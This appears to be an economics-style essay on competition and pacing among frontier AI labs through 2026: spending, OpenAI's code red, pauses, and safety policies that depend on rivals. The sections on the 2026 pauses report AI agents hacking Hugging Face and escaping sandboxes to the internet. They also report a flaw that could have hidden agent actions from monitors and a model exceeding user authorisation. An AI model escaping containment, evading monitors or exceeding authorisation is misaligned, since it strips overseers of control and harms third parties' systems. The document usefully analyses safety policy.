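Meta's spending rose by 84 per cent in 2025, but most of that increase was already in the budget it announced ten weeks before releasing Llama 4. It raised the plan to $64–72 billion on 30 April and ended the year at the top of that range. Alphabet's spending rose by 74 per cent that year, while its models were catching up with OpenAI's. The two companies' positions moved in opposite directions, but their spending grew by similar proportions, which suggests that both were responding largely to the same opportunity. Meta's plan to spend $115–135 billion in 2026 is better evidence of a reaction, since Meta made it after Llama 4 disappointed.

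A year after Llama 4, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from the new division. On Epoch AI's June 2026 scores, it was about five months behind the best model and level with Google's.

Meta's behaviour counts against the prediction that a laggard works less hard than the leader, though not decisively. These spending totals include the computers that choose posts and advertisements, and nobody outside the labs knows whether Meta spent more than OpenAI on research into frontier models. Meta spent more than it had before it fell behind. Doraszelski's model allows for this increase because a laggard has to build up the knowledge the leader already has. Meta's profitable advertising business also let it continue without persuading outside investors that it could win.

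### OpenAI's code red

By late 2025 Google had caught up with OpenAI. It released Gemini 3 on 18 November and took Epoch AI's top score from OpenAI. Gemini's monthly users had also grown, from 450 million in July to 650 million in October (Jacobs, 2025, *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT*).

Within two weeks, Altman told staff in a memo that improving ChatGPT was a "code red", the company's highest level of urgency. OpenAI would delay work on advertising, on AI agents for health and shopping, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. Altman encouraged temporary transfers to the ChatGPT team and set up a daily call for the people responsible for improving the chatbot. He asked them to make it faster, more reliable, better personalised and able to answer a wider range of questions.

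With the memo, OpenAI moved people from products that might have earned money soon to the one that Google threatened. This was almost purely reallocation, since the memo didn't change the hundreds of billions of dollars OpenAI had already committed to data centres.

OpenAI also launched a new model quickly, but not because of the memo. Jacobs reports that the model was already due the following week and that Altman said it beat Gemini in internal tests. OpenAI released it as GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3. OpenAI couldn't have trained and tested the model in the ten days after the memo, so the code red could have moved the launch by days or weeks at most.

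The delays were short. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, about two months after the memo. Even so, the case is one of the better fits for the prediction that labs work harder when a laggard draws level. OpenAI reacted quickly, focused on the product where customers could most easily switch, and used existing staff. We can't tell from the memo whether OpenAI also tested GPT-5.2 for less time, which the prediction would lead us to expect.

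### Start-ups that left the frontier

Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 to train large models. On 7 March 2024 it announced a model that, by its own account, nearly matched GPT-4 and took 40 per cent as much computing power to train. Twelve days later, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff. The company turned to selling AI to businesses, and its new chief executive said later that year that it would no longer compete to build the next generation of models.

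A large gap alone doesn't explain this. Inflection had come close to GPT-4, which was a year old by then but had held Epoch AI's top score for most of that year and had only just lost it. But the next model would have cost far more, and Inflection would have had to raise the money while Google, Meta and OpenAI were spending their own or Microsoft's. In the models of preemption, a firm can likewise quit when it is only slightly behind if it expects to lose money by staying in.

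In those models, a firm that quits gets nothing. But Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its technology, so Inflection's investors got their money back. An offer like that makes quitting attractive even to a firm with a fair chance of catching up.

Two other start-ups followed the same route in 2024. Amazon hired the founders of Adept, which said that continuing to build its own models would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money. Google rehired the founders of Character.AI, which said it would rely more on other companies' models. The basic race models leave out the pressure to raise money. The researchers who left kept working on frontier models at large companies that were themselves behind OpenAI, so total effort fell by less than the number of competitors did.

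Large companies can also lose interest in leading. Siegler observes that by August 2026 the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon had both said publicly that they were content for others to lead at the frontier. Both companies own large stakes in OpenAI and in Anthropic. A laggard that owns part of the leader shares in the leader's profits, so it has less to gain by overtaking. However, Microsoft and Amazon both still have teams that build models.

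### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to complete a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The events that followed were a response to danger, not to a change in the gap. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave two reasons for concern: the break-in and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks.

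OpenAI stopped and restarted work several times:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra until it met stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Started the largest run |
| 1–3 September | Classified Astra as Critical and began to release it |
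| 20 September | Paused training and internal use of its most capable models |
| 28 September | Had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to press reports |
| 1 October | Resumed training |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the first pause covered the part of this training that prepares models for release. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* adds that OpenAI had also stopped certain tasks in which models could run code or reach the internet.

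OpenAI had partly decided on this restraint in advance. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the safety policy it adopted in April 2025, requires safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, reports OpenAI's conclusion that Astra met that level. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said that work would stay stopped until teams met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

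The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. In the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a new approach in which models train in an offline copy of the world.

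#### Was OpenAI pacing?

OpenAI used the word itself. The order of events also fits, because a lab that is pacing itself will speed up again once its safety work reaches the standard it was waiting for, and OpenAI restarted after making its repairs. The pauses didn't depend on a promise from any rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm slows down alone only if it thinks the danger is high, but a lab could also do so if it would lose very little by slowing down.

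These pauses set OpenAI back very little. The two weeks in the summer and the 11 days in September add up to 25 days. Even if all progress at OpenAI had stopped for that long, it would have lost about 1 point on Epoch AI's index, at the pace of progress Epoch measured up to April 2026. Google, in third place in June, was about 6 points behind, so only Anthropic was close enough to benefit.

OpenAI's new monitoring is permanent and may slow its research more than its two pauses did. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power OpenAI needs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If that applied to all its research, the same chips would do 83 per cent as much. Under Gan's assumption that doubling the speed of research takes four times the computing power, research would go about 9 per cent slower. In little more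 than nine months, OpenAI would lose as much time as it did in both pauses.

Siegler lists several less flattering explanations that cynics might offer: the labs want to keep newcomers out, they need to control their spending before they sell shares to the public, or they have run out of computing power. The last is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that in September it used its strongest models and a great deal of computing power to attack its own defences, though this is the company's own account.

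Outsiders have confirmed only part of OpenAI's account. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that a pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but they hadn't checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

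Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was potentially a greater sacrifice than either pause, because new models take the top score so often that a lab can lose the lead by holding one back. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what its users authorised. Customers don't want an agent like that, so a lab that cared only about profit might have shelved it too.

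The stricter rules stayed in place after the emergency ended. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes safeguards that OpenAI published on 18 November for research, internal use and release. Under these safeguards, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an instruction.

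### What the rivals did meanwhile

Anthropic also slowed down, writing on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after its models broke into outside systems during tests. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that labs had to improve their models more slowly.

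Amodei asked for common safety standards, international coordination on the rate of progress, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Altman also promised to admit such evaluators. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using them too, since they could catch a lab racing in secret. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay, but endorsing it committed nobody to a particular speed.

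Labs continued to launch models. Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model, on 10 August, and xAI released Grok 4.6 two days later. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first restricted who could use it. The labs that had called for restraint also kept launching models. International Business Times dates the release of Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 to 28 September and Haiku 5.5 to 7 October, the day OpenAI began to roll out a GPT-6 version of ChatGPT.

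If Google, Meta and xAI are laggards, their launches fit the pacing equilibrium, in which laggards advance at full speed while the leaders slow down. But the launches fit an ordinary race just as well. They are also a poor guide to the current speed of research, because a model released in early October has usually been in training or testing since well before September. Haiku 5.5 is also a small model whose main attraction is that it costs about 75 per cent less to run than its predecessor, and a lab can release such a model without advancing the frontier.

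Labs also don't divide neatly into cautious leaders and reckless laggards. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, although he doubted that the whole industry needed to slow down. The better test will be how long each lab takes to produce its next large improvement, and whether a lab skips safety work when doing so could put it in the lead.

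### Rules that depend on rivals

Some labs have written rules for how their caution should depend on their competitors. These rules show what the labs expect to do in situations that haven't yet arisen.

From 2023 Anthropic had said it would pause if it couldn't make a dangerous model safe enough. It dropped that commitment in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third version, which took effect on 24 February. If one lab paused alone, Anthropic argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An appendix sets out three situations:

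| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make that case | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

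In the first situation, Anthropic will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The bar for "highly capable" is high. In the February version, a model met it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

None of the promises in the table covers the most dangerous case in race models, in which two labs are level and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic and OpenAI were effectively level in June 2026, so the first promise wouldn't have applied even if Anthropic's model had been capable enough.

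The first promise resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader does the opposite, slowing down when its lead is small and racing when it is large. They differ because a leader in the pacing equilibrium can trust a rival that is level with it to slow down too, whereas Anthropic wrote its policy for a world in which it can't. The second promise is closer to pacing, because Anthropic will wait if everyone else is careful. But it requires strong evidence about every competitor, and Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

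Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2026 change to Anthropic's policy was smaller than it looked. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. From October 2024 it could do so if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections. In 2026 Anthropic changed its default from strict safeguards, which it might relax if rivals were careless, to weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals are careful or far behind.

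Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. A pause would also have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. Still, they prefer an honest statement to a promise the company probably wouldn't have kept. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could have triggered a pause.

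Anthropic has since made clear that the appendix sets a minimum. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and it wrote in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. The policy therefore allowed the August pause but didn't require it. If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model largely because rivals pose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

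OpenAI's rule depends on how careful a rival is, not on how far ahead or behind it is. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI could lower its safeguards if another lab released a highly dangerous model without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm "rigorously" that this had happened, then judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the shorter wording in OpenAI's announcement, "we may adjust our requirements".

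The last condition limits how far such a rule can lower safeguards across labs. Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI was at 8 when a rival released a dangerous model at 3. OpenAI could drop to just above 3. If the rival had the same rule, it couldn't use OpenAI's drop to justify going lower, because it would have to stay above OpenAI, so the two labs would not push each other to zero. But the least careful lab would still set the minimum for both, and a third lab without such a rule could lower it further.

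The rule allows OpenAI to respond to a competitor's unsafe choice with one of its own, as players tended to do in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. In August 2026 the company instead tightened its safeguards, even though its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected similar systems to appear elsewhere. It also said it was rewriting the framework, so the 2025 rule may be changed or dropped.
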